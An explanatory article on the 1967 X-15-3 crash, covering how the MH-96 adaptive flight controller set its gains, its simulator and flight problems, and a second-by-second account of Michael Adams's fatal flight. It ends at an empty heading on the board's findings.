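# The 1967 X-15 crash and adaptive flight control without stability proofs

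## What is an adaptive flight controller, and why was one wanted in the 1950s?

An adaptive flight controller is an autopilot, or part of one, that changes its own settings in flight according to what it measures. American engineers began to build them in the second half of the 1950s, when military aircraft flew so fast and so high that no single choice of settings suited a whole flight. The best-known early design is the MH-96, which the Minneapolis-Honeywell Regulator Company (Honeywell) built for the X-15, a rocket plane for research at extreme speed and altitude. On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3, the only X-15 that carried the MH-96, broke up on the way down from high altitude after the controller had entered a violent oscillation. The pilot, Michael Adams, died.

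The crash became a stock example in control engineering. Karl Johan Åström, one of the field's founders, lists it in his lecture *Adaptive Control* (2020) among the disasters of a "brave era" when engineers flew adaptive schemes without analysing them. The usual lesson is that a self-adjusting controller needs a proof of stability before it flies. Whether the crash supports that lesson depends on what went wrong, which specialists dispute.

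### Feedback, gain and oscillation

On an aircraft's roll axis, for example, the pilot moves the stick to command a roll rate of 10 degrees per second, and a gyroscope measures the actual rate. The difference is the error. A feedback controller multiplies the error by a number, the gain, and moves the control surfaces by the result. With a gain of 0.2, an error of 10 degrees per second deflects the surfaces by 2 degrees, and both the error and the deflection shrink as the aircraft picks up the roll. If the commanded rate is zero, the same loop opposes any rolling, and engineers call it a damper. They call the system being controlled the plant, which here is the aircraft and the hydraulic actuators that move its surfaces.

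A high gain is attractive because even a small error then produces a strong correction, so the aircraft follows the command closely. The trouble is delay. Let K be the gain and L the effectiveness of the surfaces, meaning the rolling acceleration that one unit of deflection produces. Leaving out the air's own resistance to rolling,

roll acceleration = K × L × (commanded rate − actual rate).

Now suppose that the actuators and linkages respond 0.1 seconds late, and that a gust has set the aircraft rocking with a period of 0.4 seconds. The roll rate already lags the control surfaces by a quarter of a cycle, because the surfaces produce acceleration, which takes time to build up a rate. The 0.1-second delay adds another quarter, for a total of half a cycle. Engineers express this delay as an angle, the phase lag, with 360 degrees to the full cycle, so the lag here is 180 degrees. A correction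 meant to oppose the motion therefore pushes the aircraft the way it is already going.

If the correction is weak, the rocking still dies away. When K × L reaches about 15.7 per second (π divided by twice the delay), each late correction replaces the motion it should have removed, and the rocking neither grows nor fades. The gain at this point is called the critical gain. At a higher, or supercritical, gain, the oscillation grows until a physical limit, such as the top speed of an actuator, stops the growth. It then often settles into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation whose size depends on the system's nonlinearities rather than on the disturbance that started it.

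### Why a fixed gain was a compromise

The effectiveness L changes during a flight because the force on a deflected surface grows with dynamic pressure, which is half the air density times the square of the speed. This is the pressure that pushes back a hand held out of a car window. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) gives the range of dynamic pressure on the X-15 as essentially zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot, or about 90,000 newtons per square metre. Near zero, the surfaces were useless, so the pilot turned the aircraft with small rockets.

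The table uses round numbers, invented for illustration and not taken from X-15 data, to show how this affects a fixed gain. L is 2 per second squared in thin air and 40 in dense air, with the same 0.1-second delay. The response time is how long the aircraft takes to get about two thirds of the way to the commanded rate.

| | Critical gain | With a gain of 0.2 | With a gain of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
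| Thin air (L = 2) | 7.9 | sluggish, about 2.4 seconds | brisk, about a third of a second |
| Dense air (L = 40) | 0.39 | quick and stable | growing oscillation |

A gain of 0.2 is safe everywhere but performs poorly in thin air. Raising the gain to 1.1 gives good performance there, but 1.1 is nearly three times the critical gain in dense air. The designer therefore wants a gain that falls as control effectiveness rises. In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, Thompson and Welsh state the aim as making gain inversely proportional to control effectiveness, so that the pilot gets the same response everywhere.

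The X-15's ordinary, non-adaptive dampers had the dense-air version of this problem. Tremant (1962), in *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System*, traced limit cycles to slack in the control linkages, which added phase lag at very small amplitudes. In roll, they generally appeared when the pilot had set the gain selector above 6 and the dynamic pressure exceeded 500 pounds per square foot. The aircraft then rocked one to three times a second through less than one degree of bank, which pilots found annoying but no worse. Engineers reduced the phase lag, which shrank the limit cycle, but the dampers then responded to a vibration of the tail surfaces at about 13 cycles per second and kept it going, on one flight for 57 seconds, so the engineers went back to the original arrangement.

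### Scheduling the gain from air data

The standard remedy in the supersonic aircraft of the time was gain scheduling. Instruments measured the air pressure outside, the system derived speed and altitude from it, and the autopilot set its gain from a relation engineers had worked out beforehand. Philip Gregory's *Self-Adaptive Flight-Control Studies Applicable to Dyna-Soar* explains why the Air Force was dissatisfied with this method. Designers needed detailed knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics over the entire range of flight. The calculations were long, and flight tests had to confirm them. A later change to the airframe, such as a bigger tail fin, meant more testing and adjustment. The autopilot also needed usable air data at every moment.

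That last requirement was the hardest to meet at the edge of the atmosphere. According to NASA, X-15 pilots used pressure-derived airspeed and altitude only below Mach 2 and 80,000 feet, and relied on an inertial platform beyond that. A ballistic missile could avoid the problem by changing its gains on a timed schedule, because its path is known in advance, but a piloted vehicle has no such fixed path. Gregory had in mind the Dyna-Soar, a winged spacecraft that the Air Force was then planning. It would have to fly satisfactorily the first time, through regions without usable air data, while aerodynamic heating changed its structure in ways that were hard to predict.

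On the non-adaptive X-15s, the pilot could also change the gains by hand, but Tremant reports that pilots found the knobs awkward to use in flight gloves and practically impossible to reach in an inflated pressure suit.

A schedule also has a more basic weakness that better instruments would not remove. It relies on a prediction of how the aircraft behaves at a given speed and altitude, and nothing in the system checks that prediction. If an actuator wears or the aerodynamic estimates are off, the schedule keeps supplying the wrong gain.

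### The Air Force programme, 1956 to 1959

In 1956 the Air Research and Development Command, the US Air Force's branch for new technology, began to look for autopilots that would adjust themselves by measuring their own performance. The definition that lasted comes from a symposium held on 13 and 14 January 1959, whose papers Gregory (1959) collected in *Proceedings Of The Self Adaptive Flight Control Systems Symposium*. Under that definition, a self-adaptive system can change its parameters "through an internal process of measurement, evaluation, and adjustment" to suit a changing environment. Gain scheduling does not qualify because it measures the air and adjusts the gain without evaluating how the aircraft is responding.

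Evaluating an aircraft's response requires a standard of good behaviour. Many designs used a reference model, a simple system whose response the aircraft was meant to copy. In those days the model was an electronic circuit. It received the pilot's command, and the controller compared its output with the aircraft's motion. According to NASA, the X-15's models approached a commanded rate of rotation with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll.

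Elsewhere, the word "adaptive" was used much more loosely. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe many competing definitions from these years, which differed over what the system adapted, what it responded to, and how quickly it adapted. They trace the engineering use of the idea to Drenick and Shahbender, who in 1957 defined an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it.

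The Air Force concluded from the 1956 studies that a self-adaptive controller was feasible in theory, and in 1957 it awarded several contracts to find out whether one was practical. Test flights followed on two fighters, the F-94 and the F-101, and by 1958 the government was satisfied with the results. But the fighters covered too narrow a range of speed and altitude to test the idea fully, so in June 1959 the Air Force awarded a contract for an adaptive controller on the X-15.

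Gregory explains why the X-15 could stand in for the Dyna-Soar even though the two projects had no direct connection. Engineers compared an X-15 flight to 290,000 feet with a Dyna-Soar re-entry from a much higher speed. Dynamic pressure varied more and changed much faster on the X-15, so a controller that could keep up with those changes should also work on the Dyna-Soar.

### Three early methods

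The engineers agreed on the aim but differed on how a controller could find the right gain. Honeywell's controller finds the critical gain directly, by raising its gain until the actuator loop oscillates slightly and then holding it there, at the edge of instability. It needs no air data and hardly any aerodynamic knowledge, because the oscillation marks the highest usable gain. Honeywell's H. Schuck, whom Åström quotes, called the version on the F-94C simple, "deceptively so". That version applied full power in one direction or the other, depending on the sign of the error. This is useful because the push stays the same size however large the oscillation grows, so the effective gain falls as the swings get bigger. Åström illustrates this with a simulated plant whose own gain jumps from 1 to 5, although an ordinary linear controller would go unstable at any plant gain above 2.

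The drawback is that the aircraft always oscillates a little. On the F-101 the oscillation ran at four cycles per second and was about as large as the electrical noise in the recordings, and Gregory reports that pilots could not detect it. The method also assumes that any oscillation at the right frequency means the gain has reached its limit. This is a strong assumption, because the aircraft's vibration or the pilot's stick movements could also produce such an oscillation.

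Whitaker and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted to avoid oscillation. Their controller estimates whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would reduce the squared error between the aircraft and its reference model, then slowly adjusts the parameters in that direction. This use of gradient descent became known as the MIT rule. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that much the same algorithm was coming into use at the time in pattern recognition, in work that led to neural networks.

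Rudolf Kalman took a more indirect approach in 1958. Hovakimyan, a control theorist at the University of Illinois, describes his design as a self-tuning controller with explicit identification of parameters. It first estimates the numbers that describe the controlled system from recorded inputs and outputs, then computes a controller to suit them, so its performance depends on how good the estimates are. Åström places Kalman's work with process control, the regulation of factories and chemical plants, where there is more time to collect data than in a rocket plane.

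The X-15 used Honeywell's method, in a controller called the MH-96. Unlike the MIT rule, the MH-96 did not follow the gradient of an error, so later discoveries about the MIT rule do not apply to it.

None of these methods came with a general proof that the plant and the adjustment together would remain stable. Åström sums up the working style as "Develop an idea, hack a system, simulate and fly!" and says that several schemes emerged with no analysis. This is a little harsh on the 1959 symposium, whose contents list includes a technique for analysing an adaptive flight controller with a two-state switching element, and an analysis of a self-adaptive damper system that runs to more than 80 pages. Åström was kinder in the earlier *Adaptive control around 1960* (1996), calling the period very fertile, with many ideas that later proved useful.

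### The X-15 programme

The X-15 was a single-seat aircraft that North American Aviation built for a joint programme of NASA, the Air Force and the Navy. A B-52 bomber carried it to about 45,000 feet and released it at Mach 0.8. Its rocket engine then took it as fast as six times the speed of sound or as high as 350,000 feet. It glided to a landing in California, on average about 12 minutes after release. The three aircraft made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. Only the third had an adaptive controller, which first flew on 20 December 1961 and made 65 flights.

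The other two aircraft kept their ordinary dampers, so the programme gave a fair test of whether adaptation was worth the trouble. Adaptation made little difference for most of a flight. Tremant found, unexpectedly, that one combination of gain settings worked for missions beyond the speed and altitude for which North American had designed the aircraft. NASA compared pilots' ratings of the two systems and found an appreciable difference only at low dynamic pressure. Elsewhere both systems damped oscillations quickly enough, and it did not matter to the pilot whether the damping was also constant. Thompson and Welsh wrote that adaptive systems had not substantially improved handling, even on a vehicle with the X-15's performance.

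Re-entry was the exception, because the adaptive controller entered the atmosphere with a high gain, so the control surfaces took effect early and removed most of the aircraft's swaying before the air loads built up. With a fixed gain, the swaying often continued while pressure was rising rapidly, and a pilot who tried to stop it by hand could easily make it worse. In an appendix to NASA's report, one X-15 pilot called the adaptive aircraft "vastly superior" in re-entry and in flight above the atmosphere. But much of the pilot's praise was for features unrelated to adaptation: autopilot modes that held the aircraft's attitude, a better side stick, and a single control that worked both the rockets and the surfaces.

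The better argument for adaptation was that the controller could work even if engineers didn't know the aircraft's characteristics accurately. On a simulator, NASA's engineers changed the X-15's basic stability until nobody could fly it unaided, and it still handled acceptably with the adaptive controller. But they compared this with an aircraft that had no dampers, so the experiment doesn't show how much a well-chosen fixed gain would have helped.

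## How did the X-15's MH-96 controller set its own gains?

The MH-96 controlled the X-15-3 through three feedback loops, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. In each loop, a circuit called the gain changer was designed to keep the gain at the edge of oscillation, so the pilot had no gains to set in normal flight.

### From the stick to the tail

When the pilot moved the stick sideways to roll, rods and cables worked the tail's hydraulic actuators directly, as on the other two X-15s. The stick also produced an electrical signal, proportional to its displacement, that commanded a roll rate.

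That signal went first to the reference model, whose output rises gradually even if the pilot moves the stick abruptly. The models were first-order lags, meaning that the output approaches the command at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. If c is the commanded rate, m the model's output and T the time constant,

rate of change of m = (c − m) / T.

The roll model has a time constant of a third of a second, so after a sudden command of 10 degrees per second, its output reaches 6.3 degrees per second in a third of a second and 9.5 in a full second. The pitch model has a time constant of half a second, so it takes 1.5 times as long to respond.

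The controller subtracted the measured roll rate from the model's output. It passed this error through a lead filter, which offsets some of the delay in the loop by responding to how fast the error is changing, and multiplied it by the variable gain. The result drove a servo, a small hydraulic device that added its own movement to the pilot's linkage. The linkage worked the surface actuators, which moved the tail and changed the roll rate. The yaw loop had no electrical command from the pilot and only opposed yawing.

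Two Air Force engineers, Robert Johannes and Thomas Hays, and the NASA pilot Neil Armstrong, who later walked on the moon, explained why the loop needed a high gain. Their paper appeared in NASA's *Research-Airplane-Committee Report on Conference on the Progress of the X-15 Project* (1961), a month before the first flight. Let G be the total amplification around the loop, which includes both the gain and the effectiveness of the control surfaces. For slow movements,

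aircraft's roll rate = G / (1 + G) × model's output.

The aircraft reaches only half the rate it should if the loop gain G is 1, but 95 per cent of it if G is 20. At the higher gain, halving the control effectiveness lowers that only to 91 per cent. With enough gain, the aircraft therefore behaves like the model at almost any speed and altitude. Honeywell aimed for a loop that could respond three to five times as fast as the model.

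Pilots preferred different responses for the model, and the best response for re-entry was not the best for landing. The engineers considered a model that could change during flight but did not build it.

### The gain changer

Thompson and Welsh describe the gain changer as a chain of simple parts. A band-pass filter let through only signals near the frequency at which the loop would start to oscillate. A rectifier turned these into a steady voltage proportional to the size of the oscillation, and a circuit compared this voltage with a fixed reference. Small motors turned the gain down if the oscillation was too large and up if it was too small. On the X-15, the frequency was about four cycles per second. Honeywell used the lead filter to place it above the natural frequency of the aircraft's motion and below that of the slowest structural vibration.

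If A is the measured size of the oscillation, the adaptation law is roughly

rate of change of K = constant × (reference − A).

The gain K also had a fixed maximum and minimum. Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, reconstructed the law for a simulation. In this reconstruction, the gain fell quickly but rose slowly, so that it would drop before an instability could develop and otherwise stay near critical. The reconstruction is more reliable for the law's form than for its numbers, because its filter is centred on half a cycle per second, an eighth of the frequency the engineers gave in 1961.

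The simplified aircraft from the previous section shows how this law adjusts the gain as the air changes. Its control loop is on the edge of instability when K × L is about 15.7, where K is the gain and L is the control effectiveness. In thin air, where L is 2, the gain can rise to 7.9. As the aircraft descends and L rises to 40, K × L exceeds 15.7 and the oscillation grows, so the motors reduce the gain to 0.39. This returns K × L to about 15.7, and the aircraft responds to the stick as it did before.

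The gain changer did all this without estimating L or any other property of the aircraft. It didn't perform gradient descent either, since nothing in it calculated how a change in gain would affect the tracking error. It made no direct use of the tracking error at all. If the aircraft followed the model badly but did not oscillate, the gain changer would raise the gain, which is usually right. But electrical noise at four cycles per second in the circuit would make it lower the gain, even if the aircraft was following the model perfectly.

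Honeywell also used the gain to determine when the aircraft needed its small rockets, because a gain near its maximum meant that the control surfaces had little effect. According to NASA's conference paper, the rockets became available when the gains in all three axes passed 80 per cent of maximum, and the controller shut them off when the gains had fallen to 60 per cent. NASA later raised the upper figure to 90 per cent. With this automatic system, the pilot didn't have to alternate between two control sticks. But anything that lowered the gain at high altitude could also shut off the rockets, and a sharp movement of the stick did so during development. The engineers added a high-pass filter and a limiter to reduce the effect of large, slow stick commands on the gain changer, and they altered the switching logic to tolerate brief dips in gain.

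The adaptation also helped with reliability. Each axis had two electronic channels, and if one failed, the gain changer in the other raised its gain to compensate. For failures that this could not cover, Honeywell added fixed-gain channels that ran continuously alongside the adaptive ones. These set a minimum total gain, which had to be high enough to fly on in an emergency but below the critical gain in dense air. In 1961 the engineers had not fully achieved this, and they somewhat reduced the range of speeds and altitudes they expected to fly.

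### Problems on the simulator

Before connecting the system to the X-15 simulator, Honeywell had studied the design on analog computers, electronic circuits whose voltages obey the same equations as the aircraft, and had flown a similar system on the F-101. The simulator added the X-15's real hardware: a full-size cockpit, cables, linkages and hydraulic actuators, with a computer simulating the aircraft's motion. Several problems appeared immediately.

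The worst problem came from slack in the linkages, which was much greater than on the F-101. Small servo movements took up the slack without moving the tail, so the slight oscillation that the gain changer relied on could not start. During a simulated re-entry, the gain therefore stayed at its maximum while the thickening air made the control surfaces more effective. This put the loop far above its critical gain, but it did not oscillate until a disturbance was large enough to take up the slack. The oscillation then began abruptly and reached as much as 3 degrees from peak to peak at the servo.

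The servos sometimes moved faster than the surface actuators could follow. The actuators could move the tail at up to 26 degrees per second, and any excess servo movement travelled back up the linkage and kicked the pilot's stick. The engineers put restrictors in the servos to slow them to about the speed of the actuators. They also gave the stick's electrical output a dead zone, so the kicks would not act as new commands, and made the gain changer reduce excessive gain more quickly.

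These changes reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Johannes, Armstrong and Hays hoped the remaining delay might not matter in flight. The F-101's gain had also been slow to fall when engineers used the aircraft as a simulator on the ground, but turbulence had prevented the delay in the air. NASA later found, however, that slack still delayed the fall in gain on the X-15 during real re-entries.

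At four cycles per second, an oscillation of only about one degree either side of centre was enough to bring the actuators to their limit of 26 degrees per second, a state engineers call rate saturation. A smooth oscillation at that frequency, with an amplitude of *a* degrees, has a top speed of 2π × 4 × *a*, or about 25*a* degrees per second. On the simulator, the aircraft followed its model closely after a small roll command, but after a large one the surfaces fell behind and the nose swung well off to the side.

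Saturation was especially dangerous on the X-15 because the two halves of the horizontal tail controlled both pitch and roll. They moved together for pitch and in opposite directions for roll. If a large pitch command kept both halves moving at top speed, adding a roll command did not change the motion of either. The conference paper acknowledged that the aircraft could go out of control this way in some critical conditions, and recommended that pilots avoid abrupt movements there.

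The tail vibration described earlier, at 13 cycles per second, was a last problem that emerged very late, on a flight of an X-15 with ordinary dampers. The MH-96 used much higher gains, so it would have driven the vibration harder. The usual cure is a notch filter, which removes a narrow band of frequencies from the control signal. Here the notch had to be very deep, and tests on the actual aircraft showed that the engineers also had to suppress faster vibrations.

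But a notch filter also delays signals at lower frequencies, and this phase lag lowers the critical gain. The added lag made previously negligible limit cycles at about three cycles per second intolerable in all three axes. The engineers eventually accepted a weaker filter, which let through more of the structural vibration but added less lag. To make that safe, they had to lower both the maximum and the minimum gain, so the MH-96 that flew had less gain available than its designers had wanted.

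### Testing in place of a proof

Engineers could predict the critical gain for a given flight condition, and NASA compared such predictions with the gains the system reached in flight. Engineers normally use such calculations to set a gain margin, a gap between the working gain and the critical one that allows for errors. The MH-96 was designed to work with almost no margin and depended on the gain changer to correct any excess. Whether the gain changer would always do so in time depended on how the aircraft, the slack linkage, the saturating actuators and the changing gain interacted.

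A stability proof would have started from equations for all of these together and shown that the motion stays within limits whenever the starting condition and commands are within stated bounds. Dydek describes the early adaptive flight controllers as having "unproven stability properties". For the MH-96, the evidence came from tests, first on computers and the F-101, then on the simulator, and finally in increasingly demanding flights. The plan called for two flights at moderate dynamic pressure, a fast one in dense air, one into thin air to try the rockets, and two to 250,000 feet.

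Testing of this kind finds a fault only if someone happens to create the right conditions. The F-101 had too little slack to reveal the linkage problem, and the tail vibration was found on a different aircraft. Even without a proof, the engineers had written before the first flight about excessive gain during re-entry, actuators that could not keep up and the possible loss of control. But they had not established how large a command, at what gain, would start an oscillation that did not die away. A proof that left out the slack and the actuator limit would not have established this either.

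Johannes, Armstrong and Hays wrote in 1961 that their adaptive system "by no means developed itself". Its designers still needed accurate knowledge of the sensors, linkages, structure and aerodynamics, even though the finished system was less sensitive to them than a conventional one. NASA disagreed about the aerodynamics in 1971, concluding with the benefit of flight experience that a satisfactory design had not required accurate advance knowledge of them. The 1961 paper was otherwise largely right, since most of the trouble came from the linkages, the structure and the actuators.

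### The flight record

Seven of the MH-96's 65 flights were acceptance tests, and engineers had corrected every known or suspected deficiency before the fifth flight. Nine pilots then made 58 more flights, reaching altitudes of up to 354,200 feet. NASA made no serious attempt during these flights to optimise the system or find its limits, so we can learn little from a good record about how close any flight came to a limit.

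Evidence was mixed on whether the controller could cope with changes to the aircraft. In 1962 NASA decided to fly without the lower tail fin. Honeywell had added two cross-connections to coordinate roll and yaw, but on the simulator they tended to destabilise the aircraft without the fin, so engineers removed them. NASA took this to refute the idea that the system was insensitive to such changes. Engineers later put one of the connections back for several flights and could measure no effect, which NASA took as support for the same idea. The aircraft also flew with pods on its wingtips, with a distorted tail surface from another X-15, and with an extra inch of thickness on one side of the tail, and none of these affected its handling.

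Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky report in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that pilots generally rated the X-15 with the MH-96 as high as or higher than the fixed-gain aircraft. The two systems felt alike in dense air because both damped oscillations quickly. The MH-96 held the damping ratio, which is zero for an oscillation that never dies away, at about 0.5. With fixed gains, the ratio varied but stayed above 0.3 at reasonable dynamic pressures. An oscillation shrinks to about 14 per cent of its size in one cycle at a ratio of 0.3, and to about 3 per cent at 0.5.

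Pilots hardly noticed the constant response that was the main purpose of the adaptation. Thompson and Welsh explain that a pilot moves the stick until the aircraft responds as intended, without thinking about how far the stick has gone. Pilots did notice the rate command, which a fixed-gain system could also have had. With the stick centred, the aircraft held its attitude as it slowed down, so it gave none of the usual signs of losing speed. After levelling out to land, pilots had to push the stick forward when they would normally pull it back. Some distrusted the system at first, came to appreciate it, and then distrusted it again after a bad experience.

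The electronics were reliable. In 65 flights, two persistent failures affected performance, and the pilot noticed only one. Technicians found eight other failed components on the ground. By comparison, Tremant reports that malfunctions of the ordinary dampers affected a quarter of the X-15's first 45 flights, but the aircraft was new then, and human error caused 70 per cent of the malfunctions.

NASA also gives a mean time between failures of 200 hours for the MH-96 and 100 hours for the fixed-gain system. The MH-96 figure came from a reliability model. The flights could hardly test it, since 65 flights of about 12 minutes each total only 13 hours of flight after release. Neither measure counts cases where every component worked but the gain was still wrong.

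### When the gain was wrong

NASA found that the system did not operate near its critical gain most of the time. The gain was usually too low. Structural vibration, the pilot's stick movements, turbulence and electrical noise all had components at around four cycles per second, and any of these could drive the gain down.

In the atmosphere, a low gain did little harm because even the minimum gain gave acceptable handling. Low gain mattered more at high altitude. On one flight, electrical noise reduced the gains so much, and the automatic rocket control worked so poorly, that the pilot switched to the manual rocket controls.

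A gain that was too high was rarer and more dangerous. On two flights the X-15-3 briefly became uncontrollable in roll. NASA's record of one of them begins with a modest pitch command and a simultaneous roll command. The pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value for that flight condition, so even a small input could saturate the electronics. The pitch servo reached its top speed and fell behind its command. This lag weakened the pitch damping, the roll axis became unstable, and the aircraft's pitch and roll rates exceeded the recorder's range.

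The gain changer should have prevented this by reducing the gain, but saturation kept the oscillation from reaching it. Suppose a circuit can carry only voltages between −10 and +10 (the numbers are invented). An oscillation of 1 volt around zero passes through intact. Adding a steady command of 15 volts should make the signal swing between 14 and 16 volts, but the circuit puts out a constant 10. A band-pass filter after that point blocks the constant signal, so the gain changer raises the gain, as it would if there were no oscillation. On the X-15, the servo loop then became unstable, and its oscillation grew until the actuators reached their top speed, after which it sustained itself.

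NASA partly blamed how engineers had fitted the MH-96 to an existing aircraft. The pilot's stick still moved the control surfaces through the old mechanical linkage, so a pilot could easily command more than the electronics could handle. Thompson and Welsh suggest removing the linkage and flying by electrical signals alone, although they admit this was not always practical. Separate surfaces for pitch and roll, or faster servos and actuators, would also have helped.

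The programme's pilots and engineers had therefore already experienced the problem. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, describe the MH-96 as having a known tendency to enter limit cycles at or near its maximum gain. In the two earlier incidents, the loss of control was brief. In November 1967, saturation in pitch again caused a loss of roll control, just after the aircraft had come out of a spin, and this time the motion continued until the X-15-3 broke up.

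## What happened on Flight 3-65?

Flight 3-65 was the 65th flight of the X-15-3 and Michael Adams's seventh in an X-15. Adams, an Air Force test pilot with a degree in aeronautical engineering, had joined the programme in July 1966. On his third flight, in March 1967, the computer that supplied his speed, altitude and rate of climb failed, and he landed safely without those readings.

The plan for 15 November was to climb to about 250,000 feet, run several experiments and glide home, much as on the aircraft's previous two flights. One experiment, new at such heights, used a probe moved by an electric motor in a pod on the right wingtip. *X-15 Operations Flight Report*, by the project engineer (Capasso, 1967), lists the probe among the items the crew had made operational for this flight. Barshi and colleagues later used the accident board's report to reconstruct what followed to the second.

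### The electrical disturbance

The B-52 released the X-15-3 at 10:30:07 with all systems working normally, and Adams lit the engine and climbed steeply. At 10:31:07, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of the wingtip probe began to arc, or spark, which put electrical noise into the aircraft's systems until 10:33:53. Sparks jump more easily in air that thin, so a test in a low-pressure chamber might have exposed the fault on the ground. Management did not require such tests for experimental equipment it considered not critical to flight.

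At 10:31:28 Adams reported two warning lights, one for the computer and one for the instruments of the inertial flight data system, which calculated speed and altitude from the aircraft's accelerations. Six seconds later, with the lights still on, he switched several of his readings to that same system and put his main attitude display into a special mode. The engine burned for about 85 seconds on a typical high-altitude flight, so it probably stopped around this time. The aircraft then coasted upwards into air too thin for its control surfaces to work, and only the small rockets could turn it.

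The noise probably affected those rockets by lowering the MH-96 gains that kept them switched on. Barshi and colleagues do describe the rockets as intermittent during this part of the flight. A popular account, Osprey Publishing's *Fatal X-15 Crash in the Mojave*, gives the similar explanation that the controller responded as if the aircraft were lower in the atmosphere.

Accounts differ on how much the disturbance affected control. According to NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams*, it degraded control slightly and Adams had adequate backup controls. Barshi and colleagues conclude that he had no reliable control while the disturbance lasted, which better fits what happened over the next two minutes.

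### The drift to the right

At 10:31:40 Adams began to rock the wings so that a camera could scan the horizon. He was supposed to bank 10 degrees to each side, but the aircraft rolled two or three times as far as planned. *Breaking the Mishap Chain* (Merlin, Bendrick and Holland, 2012) says the reasons have never been clear. Intermittent rockets are a plausible cause, since a pilot can hardly stop a roll at a chosen angle if the rockets keep cutting out.

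When the manoeuvre ended at 10:32:00, the nose was drifting slowly to the right, and Adams did not correct it. He spent 15 seconds checking the computed flow angles, and at about 10:32:27 he reported that the pitch and roll dampers had disengaged. Merlin and colleagues write that the MH-96 repeatedly shut itself off from early in the climb, leaving Adams to fly by hand. But Capasso, in a report written 12 days after the crash, mentions only one trip-out and a reset, and the controller must have been on later for its oscillation to occur.

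At 10:32:50 Adams started a task that required him to hold the aircraft's attitude precisely. A second later the flight controller told him he was reaching his peak altitude at "about 261", meaning 261,000 feet. Most later accounts put the peak at 266,000. The difference has little bearing on the crash, but the two figures fall on either side of 50 miles (264,000 feet), the altitude above which the Air Force counted a flight as a space flight. The Air Force awarded Adams astronaut wings after his death.

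Near the peak, the nose pointed about 15 degrees to the right of the flight path, and the drift paused. A programme member recalls in a NASA history (2015) that the yaw began only at this point. At 10:33:05 Adams switched to the left-hand stick, which controlled the rockets directly. The drift then resumed, and within about 30 seconds the aircraft was travelling sideways. In near-vacuum this did not change its path, and Adams could not have felt it as he would have at lower altitude. But the X-15 was already falling towards denser air, which would push hard against its side.

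### A needle with two meanings

Adams's main instrument was a ball that showed the aircraft's pitch, roll and heading, with two bars across it. In the normal mode, the vertical bar showed sideslip, the angle by which the nose pointed left or right of the direction of travel. The horizontal bar showed the angle by which the nose pointed above or below it. For this flight, a switch could make the vertical bar show small errors in roll instead, which helped with manoeuvres such as the wing-rocking.

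When the vertical bar sits to the right of centre in the normal mode, the pilot should yaw right, and X-15 pilots learned to turn the nose toward the bar. In the roll mode, the same bar position means the pilot should correct roll and leave yaw alone. A pilot who mistakes the roll error for a yaw error fires the yaw rockets and turns the nose away from the flight path. The bar does not show this yaw error because it is displaying roll.

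The investigators compared the recorded rocket commands with the display and found that Adams had yawed right when the vertical bar moved right, as if it showed sideslip. By coincidence, the bar seemed to respond to his commands, so he had little reason to suspect the mistake. He had spent about 23 hours in the simulator for this flight, and on his earlier X-15 flights the bar had always shown sideslip.

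Merlin and colleagues fault the display for not showing which mode was in use. However, a labeled photograph of the panel in the slides by Barshi and colleagues shows an indicator light with the selection switch. Both accounts can be right, because a pilot staring at one needle can easily miss a light elsewhere on the panel.

It is less clear that Adams forgot to move the switch. Merlin and colleagues say that the checklist called for the normal mode straight after the wing-rocking, but they also quote the board as saying that the flight plan called for it "for reentry". If the board was right, the display may still have been in the planned mode when Adams took the left-hand stick, and his mistake was to misread it. Barshi and colleagues similarly say that he responded to the roll display as if it were in its normal mode.

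### What ground control saw and said

The flight controller was William "Pete" Knight, another X-15 pilot, who had flown at Mach 6.7 six weeks earlier. His control room had no display of where the aircraft's nose pointed. At 10:32:43 he told Adams that he was "right on the heading", and at 10:33:01 that his heading was going in the right direction. Knight can only have been judging by the flight path, which was fine. The nose was well off to the right, but Adams could easily have taken the calls as confirmation that it was pointing the right way.

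The team on the ground did have other signs of trouble. All the data from the aircraft became erratic at 10:31:07, and one controller noticed that the transmitted altitude and speed disagreed with radar. During the wing-rocking, another team member noticed that the pitch and roll servos were moving more than usual and told the flight controller that Adams was having a control problem. Knight also acknowledged the warning lights and the loss of the dampers. But nobody stopped the experiments, and at 10:33:25 Knight told Adams that he was a little high but in "real good shape".

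Fourteen seconds later, Adams said the aircraft seemed "squirrelly". At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. Two seconds later, the ground called about putting the experiment away and turning the camera on. Adams reported the spin twice more, at 10:34:16 and 10:34:19. According to NASA's biography, the controllers could see only large, slow pitching and rolling motions, and some thought he might be exaggerating.

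They could have done little to help by then. The X-15 had no recommended spin recovery procedure, and engineers knew nothing about how it behaved in a supersonic spin.

### The dive and the break-up

The aircraft had gone out of control at about 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5. Adams held the controls against the spin, using both the tail surfaces and the rockets. After three turns, at 10:34:30, the spin stopped and left the X-15 upside down in a dive of about 45 degrees at Mach 4.7. NASA's biography attributes the recovery to some combination of his technique and the aircraft's natural stability, while Merlin and colleagues attribute it mostly to stability. The X-15 came out of the spin at 118,000 or 120,000 feet, depending on the account, high enough for Adams to roll upright, pull out and set up a landing.

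At 10:34:37 the MH-96 entered a limit cycle. It drove the tail surfaces back and forth between their limits as fast as they could move, and the aircraft pitched more and more violently as it fell into denser air. The biography gives vertical loads of more than 15 g in both directions, while Merlin and colleagues give 12 g, "possibly more". Both sources give 8 g sideways. Adams was probably unconscious and did not eject, and at that speed and height the ejection seat would almost certainly not have saved him. At 10:34:54, at about 65,000 feet and Mach 3.93, the X-15-3 began to break up.

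Two published times for the end of the flight look wrong. The slides by Barshi and colleagues give 10:34:58 as the time the largest pieces hit the ground, four seconds after the break-up. At its descent rate of 160,000 feet per minute, the aircraft would have fallen only about 11,000 feet in that time. The biography puts the break-up 10 minutes and 35 seconds after launch, but the clock times put it at 4 minutes and 47 seconds. The biography's figure may be a garbled clock time near 10:35.

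### The board's findings

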